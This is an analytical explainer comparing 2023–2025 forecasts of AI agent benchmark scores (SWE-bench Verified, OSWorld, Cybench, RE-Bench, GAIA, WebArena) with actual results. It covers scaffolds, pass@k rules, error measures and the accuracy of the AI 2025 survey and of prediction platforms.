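# How forecasts of AI agent benchmark scores compared with the results

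## What is an agent benchmark forecast, and how is it scored?

An agent benchmark forecast is a prediction of the score that AI agents will reach on a standard test by a given date, or of the date when they will reach a given score. Between 2023 and 2025, survey respondents, expert panels, traders on prediction platforms, statisticians and superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) made such predictions about coding, web use, computer use and security work. Most of the dates have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with the results. One well-documented set came from the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which the explainer site AI Digest opened at the end of 2024, during a public argument over whether AI progress was stalling. Manifold and Metaculus, two public forecasting sites, also ran the same questions.

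Judging a forecast requires more than subtracting it from the result. A benchmark score depends on the model, the software around it, the number of attempts and who measures it. A five-point miss can also be trivial or large, depending on where on the scale it falls.

### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

An agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a desktop. The model itself only produces text, so a program around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the instructions and tools, runs the model's commands, feeds the output back and manages what the model can still see of its earlier work. The research organisation Epoch AI uses about the simplest scaffold possible. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes a loop in which the model reasons, calls one tool, then sees the output and a reminder of its remaining budget.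 Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of text, a short word or less) in a single attempt.

Elicitation is the effort that goes into the scaffold, prompts and computing time to get the best score from a given model. It can make a large difference. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, using a simple scaffold with three tools and a cap of 50 messages. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the model at 38.0%, Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* cites 49%, and the best public scaffold known to use it reached 62.2%. Anthropic released two versions under that name and not every figure specifies which was used, so the version may explain some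 of the spread, though probably not most of it. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the strongest scaffolds allow more computing time and often build in knowledge of the test, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing test cases and retrying. They extrapolated that scores would reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation and January 2028 with the simple scaffold.

Sources disagree on how far this still holds for newer models. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and ranks the scaffold as the largest single influence on the score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three production scaffolds and, as a control that earlier comparisons lacked, repeated runs with nothing changed. No scaffold led across the models. On their larger task set,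 they could establish that eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. But the scaffold OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and, on a harder task set, led a rival by 14 points with another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found modest score gaps of 0 to 8 points on a terminal benchmark, but a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task.

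*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) offers a clue to the disagreement. It compared two scaffold configurations using the same model and the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the model could see only 20,480 tokens at a time, a scaffold that shortened old tool output and interrupted repeated failures raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. When the model could see 262,144 tokens, the two configurations had similar results. So finished products that all handle the basics tend to score alike, while a scaffold that leaves the model too little context can lower its score substantially. The low scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet look more like the effect of such a scaffold, though nobody has run that comparison directly.

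Some variation in scores has nothing to do with the agent's skill. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified produced scores up to 6 points apart. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing the computing resources available to the agent shifted scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by 6 points, with the model and scaffold held fixed. The same kind of change shifted SWE-bench scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises treating leaderboard gaps under 3 points with scepticism unless the setups match. A forecast that misses by two points should be judged with similar caution, because the miss may be noise.

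### The benchmarks

**SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 software problems taken from GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests for open-source projects. The agent receives the code and the issue text, then edits the code, and unit tests check the fix. Human developers screened the problems, but Epoch AI still estimates that 5 to 10% of them contain errors. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores because models had seen some of the problems in training.

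**OSWorld** has 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications, such as updating a spreadsheet from screenshots of receipts. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). The maintainers have since changed many of the tasks.

**Cybench** takes 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and about 25 hours for the hardest. Forecasts are scored against results from the "unguided" setting, where the agent gets no list of intermediate steps.

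**RE-Bench**, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. Each problem is measured in its own unit, so METR converts the results to a common scale on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The final score is the average across the problems. Scores can exceed 1. Skilled engineers with eight hours per task had a median score of 0.66, and those at the 90th percentile reached 1.22.

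**GAIA** and **WebArena** test web use. GAIA has complex questions that require web searches and reasoning, and WebArena has tasks on working copies of ordinary websites, such as a shop or a forum.

Forecasters also often predict an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

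### What a question has to fix

A forecast of how well agents will do on SWE-bench Verified can be checked only if there are written rules for resolution, the official decision on what the result was. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* sets the deadline at 31 December 2025 and names AI Digest as the deciding source. An agent's computing may not cost more than a human's wages for the same task, and the resolver may adjust or throw out a score inflated by training on the test questions. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* sets no limit on computing and accepts a paper, a leaderboard entry or "another credible source" as proof. A run too expensive to count for the first question could therefore settle the second.

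The number of attempts matters even more. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is 10%. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving each task in the easier half rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so the same agent's pass@10 is about 45%.

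AI Digest's policy was to allow agents roughly what the humans had been allowed, which gave different rules for different tests:

- SWE-bench Verified: pass@1 only, since a working programmer cannot consult the grading tests. On this ground Binksmith and colleagues left out a widely reported 71.7% for OpenAI's o3, which they describe as the best of five attempts.
- OSWorld: pass@1 only, because the human testers apparently had one try and no view of the scoring, as Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* explains.
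- Cybench: up to ten attempts. Contest teams can usually submit more than once but not without limit, and Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* presents the number ten as a judgement call.
- RE-Bench: pass@k accepted, because the human engineers could see their scores as they worked, according to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*. The record at the end of 2024 was the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task.

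A forecast also needs to specify which tasks are scored. The Cybench rules specify the original 40 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, developers have often dropped tasks that would not run on their machines. OpenAI, for example, scored o3 on 477 of the 500. If an agent would have failed all 23 missing tasks, a reported 80% would be about 76% on the full set. The actual effect is probably far smaller. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it had trouble with would change one model's published score by 0.1 of a point.

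Finally, the result can depend on who tests the model. AI Digest's survey also included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Forecasters started from the best score known at the time, o3's score of about 25% in OpenAI's internal testing. Epoch AI, whose testing decided the final result, never got more than about 18.7% from o3. Part of any later improvement therefore only made up the difference between the two organizations' measurements.

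### Four ways to measure a miss

In a made-up example, the best score today is 40%, the forecast for a year from now is 70%, and the result is 60%.

The error in *percentage points* is the forecast minus the result. Here it is 10 points, so the forecast was too high. This measure is the easiest to read, but it doesn't account for how much change the forecaster was trying to predict. A 10-point error is worse when the expected rise was 30 points than when it was 60.

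The *gain ratio* is the actual rise divided by the forecast rise. In the example, it is (60 − 40)/(70 − 40) = 0.67, so the score rose two-thirds as much as forecast. A ratio above 1 means progress was faster than forecast. (The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a related measure called a "pace multiplier", where 1 means progress is on schedule.) The ratio is unreliable when the starting score is uncertain. AI Digest told its respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. A forecast of 65% would imply a rise of 30 points from the first figure and 20 from the second.

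*Difference in log-odds.* The log-odds of a score p, written as a fraction, are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the same rise in log-odds takes more percentage points in the middle of the scale than near the top. In the example, the log-odds are −0.41 for the start, 0.85 for the forecast and 0.41 for the result, so the forecast was too high by 0.44. The actual rise in log-odds divided by the forecast rise is 0.81/1.25, or about 0.65, which is close to the plain gain ratio because all three scores lie near the middle.

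The argument for using log-odds is that benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the maximum. Pimpale and colleagues fitted an S-curve of this shape, score = σ(ax + b), where σ is the logistic function and x can be a model's release date. Taking log-odds turns the curve into the straight line ax + b. If the curve is right and x is the release date, log-odds rise by the same amount each year, whatever the score.

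Forecasts can be scored by how many months early or late they were. Some questions ask for a date. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), 13 forecasters had a median of September 2025. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so that median was at least three months too early. If a question asks for a score, the error has to be converted into months, and the conversion is only as good as the assumption that progress is steady. In the invented example, the log-odds rose by 0.81 in twelve months. At that pace, the forecast rise of 1.25 would take about 18.5 months, so progress was roughly six and a half months behind the forecast.

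Near the ceiling the measures come apart. These three invented cases, each with a year between forecast and result, include two that are identical in points and in gain ratio:

| Start → forecast, result | Points too high | Gain ratio | Log-odds too high | Log-odds ratio | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 70%, 60% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 40% → 55%, 50% | 5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
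| 80% → 95%, 90% | 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 11 |

In one case, the forecaster expected agents to fail on 5% of tasks and they failed on 10%, so the forecast was half the true failure rate. In another, the forecaster expected failures on 45% of tasks and the result was 50%, so the forecast was only a tenth too low. Both forecasts were off by five percentage points, but the first error would matter far more to anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

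However, the log-odds formula assumes a maximum score of 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, an agent that doesn't cheat can score at most about 95%, so scores should first be divided by 0.95. A forecast of 90% against a result of 80% is then off by 1.22 in log-odds instead of 0.81. This correction matters most at saturation, when top scores are so near the practical maximum that the test no longer separates systems. RE-Bench has no natural 100%, so any log-odds figure for it depends on a guess at the maximum. Pimpale and colleagues assumed 1.67, while Epoch AI averaged the estimated limits of the seven tasks and got 1.82.

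### Medians and 80% intervals

A group's forecast is usually reported as a median, the middle value when the forecasts are sorted. If five people answer 50, 55, 60, 65 and 100, the median is 60 and the average is 66. Changing the 100 to 70 lowers the average to 60 but doesn't change the median. Organisers therefore prefer the median for open surveys, where a few people enter extreme numbers. Prediction markets often need one more step because traders bet on ranges. At one point Manifold showed about a 5% chance of a score below 75%, a 59% chance of a score from 75 to 85%, and the rest on higher scores. The median is the score at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, which is about 83% if the probability is spread evenly across the 75–85% range.

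Forecasters give an 80% interval to show how confident they are, which a median alone doesn't show. The interval is a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result, typically with a 10% chance that the result falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of their 80% intervals contain the result, over many unrelated questions. A lower share suggests overconfidence, and a much higher share suggests that the ranges were too wide to be useful.

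One question cannot show whether forecasters are well calibrated, however many people answer it. They all face the same outcome, so one surprising result can fall outside many of their intervals at once. In AI Digest's survey, Epoch AI found that 87.0% of intervals contained the result on SWE-bench Verified and 70.0% did on Cybench. The gap may be due more to how the two benchmarks happened to turn out than to any change in the respondents' judgement between questions.

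An interval can miss the result even when the median is close. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) covered the older and larger SWE-bench. The median forecast was 30.9%, and the forecasters gave a 50% chance to a result between 29.4% and 34.8%. The result was 29.38%, about 1.5 points below the median and just below the range.

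## How accurate was the AI 2025 survey of 421 forecasters?

AI Digest ran the survey with Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, researchers at the AI Futures Project. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. The respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench.

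### Who answered

Five questions asked for the best score by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, Cybench, RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The other questions covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology. Every question was optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each of the four about agents, which were all the benchmark questions except FrontierMath. Forecasters gave a median estimate and, optionally, an 80% interval. AI Digest showed them the best AI score it knew of, some information on human performance, and the rules for resolving the question. The group forecast is the median of the individual medians.

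The organisers recruited through Twitter, AI Digest's mailing list and their own contacts, and the respondents were not representative of any wider group. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% by 2040. AI Digest's question defined the term as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

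The survey mostly reflects what people in and around the AI safety community believed at the turn of 2025, so it can't show what AI researchers in general or the public expected. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. If that's right, the forecasts that were too low are more informative about other people's expectations than the one that was too high. A more typical group would probably have underestimated the Cybench and OSWorld results by even more, but might have come closer on SWE-bench Verified.

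The survey's 421 responses were not all independent. Binksmith and colleagues mention that the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford shared their own forecasts, and that some of their followers may then have taken part. Some of those followers may have used the shared forecasts as a starting point. Respondents also relied on the same background material, so a mistake in it could have skewed many responses in the same direction.

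### Forecasts and results

The last three columns use the measures explained above. A positive error means the forecast was too high. RE-Bench has no log-odds figure because its scores have no natural maximum.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result | Gain ratio | Log-odds error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | 0.78 | +0.55 |
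| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 1.35 | −0.57 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 1.74 | −1.03 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.06 | n/a |

Respondents correctly expected very large gains within a year. On the three tests with percentage scores, the average miss was about 13 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 40. That baseline is easy to beat, but many people were arguing in late 2024 that progress had stalled, and they would have done much worse than the respondents.

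The SWE-bench Verified error is the smallest of the three in percentage points, but in log-odds it is about as large as the OSWorld error because it falls nearer the top of the scale. Forecasters expected the best agent to fail on 12% of the tasks, and it failed on 19%. The Cybench error is the largest on both measures. Forecasters expected failures on 38% of tasks, more than twice the actual 18%.

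Assuming that log-odds rose steadily over a twelve-month year, Cybench reached its forecast score about six months early and OSWorld about three months early, while SWE-bench Verified was on course to reach its forecast of 88% about five months late. Actual progress was less steady. Binksmith and colleagues put the SWE-bench Verified record at 70% by May 2025, a gain of 15 of the 33 points that the median forecast required, with well over half of the year left. OSWorld was about halfway to its forecast by April. Both forecasts therefore looked reasonable in the spring, but OSWorld finished above its forecast and SWE-bench Verified finished below.

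Epoch AI concluded that the median forecast did well on every benchmark except Cybench, but at the time the recorded OSWorld result was 66.3%. The later correction to 72.6% doubled the OSWorld error from 6.3 points to 12.6 and raised the gain ratio from 1.18 to 1.35. Manifold's matching market, which also used AI Digest as its source, resolved to the 70–80% range. Epoch AI had called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", which is harder to defend now, and two of the four agent forecasts were clearly too low.

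Anthropic got only 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks running, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those, or 82%. On all 40 tasks, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether the model solved the missing one, and neither score would change the conclusion.

Starting scores matter more, at least for the gain ratio. The SWE-bench Verified record rose from 55% to 62% during December 2024, while the survey was running. Measured from 62%, the gain ratio is 0.73. Epoch AI also lists the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 as a starting score, although AI Digest's rules exclude it. Measured from 71.7%, the ratio is 0.56. On Cybench, starting from the 45% that the organisers had missed raises the ratio from 1.74 to 2.18, although respondents who knew about the 45% would presumably have forecast more than 62%. The choice of starting score never changes whether a forecast was too high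 or too low, but it changes the gain ratio too much for the second decimal place to be meaningful.

### How solid is the RE-Bench result?

The forecast that looks best in the table is being compared with the weakest measurement. The question covered all seven of the original tasks, as the title of Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* shows, but 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them.

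By a rough calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's score across all seven tasks would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the two missing tasks, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The gain ratio would then be between 0.76 and 1.27, so the survey's best forecast could have been moderately too high or too low. The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement, with estimated maximum scores from 1.25 to 2.53. The average maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but for five tasks it ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.

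Epoch AI also notes that the resolution used Gemini 3 Pro because it had a score, and that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have done better if someone had tested them. Testing more models could only have raised the best score, and if it had, the forecast of 1.1 would have been too low. We can say at most that 1.1 was a good forecast of the best score anyone measured, and it is much less clear whether it was a good forecast of what the best available model could score.

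The forecast of 1.1 was ambitious, well above the median engineer's score of 0.66 and not far below the 90th percentile of 1.22. The best of eight human attempts scored 1.27, and Binksmith and colleagues took the forecasts to mean that agents would close most of the gap to that level within the year. However, the comparison favors agents more than it appears to, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting score of about 0.6 was the best of 128 attempts per task. The rules allowed this partly because the whole run cost about $1,300, compared with an estimated $1,500 for a typical engineer.

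Some respondents gave forecasts above 1.82, which Epoch AI calls the theoretical maximum. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents hadn't considered the limit at all. That may be slightly harsh, because the task limits behind the 1.82 are estimates of what a person could achieve in a week, and the survey's own material put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0. A forecast of 1.9 was therefore extremely optimistic but not impossible, though forecasts well above 2.0 are harder to excuse.

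A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On RE-Bench, those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that companies would optimise heavily for this kind of task, that the tasks suited models trained to reason at length, and that fast feedback would help. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little argument (one called the number "a naive guess"). Those in between relied more on past rates of improvement, and the recorded result fell in their range. This is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI notes that they extrapolated to quite different numbers and often didn't say which data they had used.

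### Before and after o3

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which had much better reported scores in coding and mathematics than its predecessors. People who responded after the announcement therefore had information that earlier respondents lacked. The leaderboard in Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it.

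Binksmith and colleagues found that the later forecasts were generally more bullish. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath, which tests mathematics rather than agents, was roughly 30 points too low before the announcement and 10 points too high after it. The combined median of 40% almost matched the result of 40.7%, even though neither group was especially close. The combined medians for the agent benchmarks could be misleading in the same way, because they also mix the two groups, in a ratio of about one to two. A survey that closed in mid-December would have produced lower medians.

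The lower numbers would probably have been more accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where the combined median was too high. On Cybench and OSWorld, the extra optimism should have helped, because even the combined medians were too low. But the announcement was less directly informative about those two benchmarks. Cybench, for instance, still had no public o3 score in May 2025, so respondents had to guess to what extent better reasoning would help models break into computer systems.

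Epoch AI says the organisers also updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey launched, and some of the explanations for lower SWE-bench Verified forecasts still used 55% as the starting point. A difference between early and late forecasts may therefore reflect the new reference scores as well as o3.

Lifland gives his colleagues' places both on the whole leaderboard and within their own group, and these suggest that the later forecasters did better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, forecast before o3 and came 41st of 413 overall and 8th of the 138 early forecasters. Only seven of the 40 people above him were therefore early, compared with about 13 expected if timing had made no difference. His colleague Thomas Larsen forecast after o3 and came 16th overall and 14th in the later group, so two of the 15 people above him were early, compared with an expected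 five.

Waiting seems to have helped forecasters. It is unclear how much it helped on the agent questions, because the ranking combines several topics and the announcement was most informative about mathematics. The later group also had up to a month of other news. This extra information makes it unfair to compare an early forecaster's rank directly with a late one's, and Lifland was right to report both.

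### Did respondents know how uncertain they were?

Fewer than half of the respondents gave an 80% interval. Epoch AI counted how many of the valid ones contained the result:

| Benchmark | Respondents | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |

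Across the four rows, 456 of the 552 intervals (82.6%) contained the result, very close to the ideal 80%. But the intervals were for only four results, so they are much weaker evidence of good calibration than 552 independent tests would be.

If everyone in a group gave the same 80% interval on each of the four questions, and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated group would see at least three of the four results fall inside its intervals 82% of the time. A badly overconfident group, whose "80%" intervals contain the result only 60% of the time, would still see this 48% of the time. Three hits out of four would therefore barely help to tell the groups apart. The actual respondents disagreed with each other, which makes the problem less extreme but doesn't remove it. The questions also aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to move together,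 perhaps because they all reflect the underlying model's general capability, so one unexpectedly strong model could make several forecasts wrong at once.

Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals were. Epoch AI describes the forecasters as quite uncertain about OSWorld, and wide intervals would explain how 85.8% of them could contain the result when the median forecast missed by more than 12 points. The 85.8% may itself be too high, because Epoch AI's discussion of OSWorld still uses the old result of 66.3%. If the interval count does too, it wrongly includes forecasters whose ranges ended between 66.3% and 72.6%.

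On Cybench, 70.0% of respondents' intervals contained the result, so the error was not limited to the median forecast. Respondents did even worse on the revenue question, where only 57.7% of 111 intervals did. They were therefore not generally underconfident, although the high figures on the other three agent benchmarks might suggest they were.

### Did people with early timelines forecast better?

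Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that these views don't have to go together, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still put human-level AI decades away if they think the benchmarks measure little of what human workers do. Epoch AI treats this as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

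Forecasters with timelines of 2030 or earlier had nearly the same accuracy on the benchmark questions as those with later timelines. On the leaderboard's scale, where higher is better, the earlier group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059, with medians of +0.023 and +0.088. These differences are small, since individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI's significance test gave p = 0.39, which means that if the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

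The test did not detect a difference between the groups, but that doesn't show that there is none. It also treats respondents as independent observations, even though they were all forecasting the same few results. If SWE-bench Verified scores had risen faster that year, the more aggressive group might have been more accurate.

A year of benchmark scores can't show whose timelines are right, because respondents with later timelines forecast the scores at least as well as those with earlier ones. Lifland himself reports that the two groups performed similarly. He argues that one might "naively" infer that the world is on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, since the median respondent expected it then and the median benchmark forecast was about right. The same reasoning applied to respondents with later timelines would put the world on track for a later date.

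### The leaderboard and Ajeya Cotra's third place

Lifland chose the scoring method for the leaderboard and was in charge of the resolution decisions, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Epoch AI gives the range of the scores but not the formula. Both timeline groups averaged close to 0 on the benchmark questions, so a score near 0 there seems to mean a fairly ordinary set of forecasts. The range extends much further below 0 than above it, so avoiding a very bad forecast apparently mattered more to the score than being exactly right.

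Lifland's colleagues did well under this system. Vollmer came 10th, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, though Kokotajlo made his forecasts before o3. Compared with other respondents, they were strongest on Cybench, where progress exceeded the group's median forecast, and on public concern about technology, which grew less than the group expected. Vollmer's worst question was SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen's and Kokotajlo's was RE-Bench. On those questions, all three predicted more progress than was recorded. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record elsewhere, came 14th.

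Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third. She entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and the rankings above imply that she was first or second among the 138 early forecasters. Yet in a review of her predictions, she describes herself as "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

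Both facts can be true because a rank depends on how far off everyone else was. If she overestimated Cybench, her forecast was between 82% and 100%, so she missed by at most 18 points, while the median forecast missed by 20. On OSWorld, any overestimate below about 85% would also have beaten the median. The margin was narrower on SWE-bench Verified, where the median was also too high and she would have needed a forecast below 88% to beat it. Someone who was slightly too optimistic on every benchmark could therefore rank ahead of most of a group that was far too pessimistic about one.

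The same was true of her revenue forecast. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion in December 2025, and the median respondent predicted $16 billion. The result was about $30.5 billion, and she says she "completely bombed" the question.

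## How did prediction platforms, expert panels and superforecasters do?

The forecast for OSWorld on Metaculus, a prediction platform, was much better than the one from AI Digest's survey. By late February 2025, a small group on Metaculus had settled on about 71%, while the survey's median was 60%. The result was 72.6%. Survey respondents gave their numbers once, but forecasters on a prediction platform can revise theirs as news arrives.

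That doesn't show that platforms generally forecast agent scores well. Most of their questions about agents drew between 3 and 25 people, and another group on Metaculus missed the SWE-bench Verified result by 13 points that same month. For several of the closest matches, people could still change their forecasts when the answer was nearly known. Expert panels had far more members, but their best-known benchmark forecasts are about tests that don't involve agents.

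### Questions about the end of 2024

In March 2024, Metaculus and the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard opened a series of questions on how AI would score by the end of the year. *AI Benchmarks Series* (christian, 2024) announced the questions, which covered agents' ability to replicate and adapt on their own and scores on GAIA and other benchmarks, and credited Eli Lifland's work as the inspiration. Romeo Dean, who later ran AI Digest's survey with Lifland, appears to have written the questions under the username romeodean. The platform questions and the survey therefore came largely from the same small group of people, so an oversight in one could easily recur in the other.

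Three of these questions were about agents and have known results. The table also includes a Metaculus question from August 2024, for which forecasters predicted a date instead of a score.

| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the full SWE-bench by the end of 2024 | 24 March 2024 | 25 | 30.9% | 29.38% | 1.5 points too high |
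| Best score on GAIA by the end of 2024 | 24 March 2024 | 19 | 65% | 65.12% | 0.1 points too low |
| Best score on WebArena by the end of 2024 | 24 March 2024 | 13 | 58.3% | 57.1% | 1.2 points too high |
| Date of the first 75% on SWE-bench Verified | 16 August 2024 | 11 | 2 August 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 51 days too late |

The three forecasts look very accurate. The record was 32.33% when the GAIA question opened, according to the matching question on Manifold, so the best score doubled in about nine months. The crowd forecast in *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) was within an eighth of a percentage point of the result, for a gain ratio of 1.00.

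But Metaculus let people update their forecasts until 31 December, and the medians in the table are apparently the last ones before closing. The same series included a question on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that doesn't involve agents. In romeodean (2024), *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?*, the crowd forecast was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%. OpenAI had announced that result for o3 on 20 December, eleven days before the question closed, so forecasters could get it right without predicting anything.

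The WebArena forecast has the same shape. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the WebArena benchmark before 2025?* (2024), a quarter of the crowd's probability lay below 57.0%, half below 58.3% and three-quarters below 68.0%. The quarter just below the median therefore spans 1.3 points, and the quarter just above it spans 9.7. Forecasters would produce this shape if they could see a record of about 57% and were unsure only whether someone would beat it before the new year. The full SWE-bench forecast was lopsided in the same way.

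Metaculus also gives the crowd a "baseline score", which averages its performance over a question's whole life. A forecaster who treated every possible result as equally likely would score zero. The crowd scored 47.9 on WebArena, and Metaculus lists 59.1 for the full SWE-bench, so on average its forecasts were better than that. But zero is easy to beat, and the average includes the good late forecasts, so it is still unclear how well the crowd did in spring 2024, when the forecasts would have been useful.

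Older assessments of Metaculus have the same limitation. Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress, 69 of which had clear results by June 2023, and mostly judged the site's forecast at the moment each question closed. It also mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too fast. Later forecasts about agents don't simply continue that pattern, since the survey's biggest errors were underestimates.

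The question in the Harvard series that dealt most directly with autonomous agents was *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), which asked how many of a set of METR's tasks agents would complete. Metaculus annulled it after eight people had made forecasts, so it produced no result.

### Few checkable forecasts of web-agent scores

There are very few checkable forecasts of web agents' benchmark scores, even though these agents were among the most discussed AI products of 2024 and 2025. The clearest examples are the questions on GAIA, which had 19 forecasters, and WebArena, which had 13. For both, the only surviving forecast is from close to the deadline. The survey included no web benchmark, although OSWorld's desktop tasks include some that use a browser.

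Even a good early forecast of WebArena scores would have been hard to interpret. Steel.dev, which sells browser tools, lists 14.41% for the original GPT-4-based agent and 78.24% for humans on its *WebArena* leaderboard. The company warns that scores can change with the scaffold, the actions the agent can take in the browser, and the number of retries or steps. Many entries come from a public tracker, and Steel.dev recommends checking whether anyone has independently reproduced a score. A forecaster therefore had to predict which entries the person resolving the question would accept, as well as how good agents would become.

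The GAIA question specified the hidden test set instead of the public validation set and ruled out human assistance. However, it allowed sources other than the official leaderboard. This helps when the leaderboard is slow to update, but people could dispute the outcome if a company reports a higher score itself.

### Different versions of SWE-bench

Manifold's question for 2024, *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, resolved to "no". At the end of that year, the best score was 29.38% on the full test and 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so the question would have resolved to "yes" if it had used Verified. One participant had proposed that change, partly because the full test contains problems that no agent can be expected to solve.

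The answer depended on whether the question meant the human-checked subset of SWE-bench, which probably didn't exist when the question was written. OpenAI released the subset in August 2024 to measure software skill more reliably (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). After that, "the SWE-bench score" could commonly mean either of two scores about 30 points apart.

The same ambiguity affects Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024*. In September 2024, its 24 traders gave a 70% chance to a best score between 35% and 60%, and 26% to a score between 15% and 35%. The record on the full test was 29.38% in December, so it can't have been above 35% in October. On Verified, a score in the higher range was quite plausible. The traders may have expected too much progress within a month, or they may have been looking at the Verified leaderboard.

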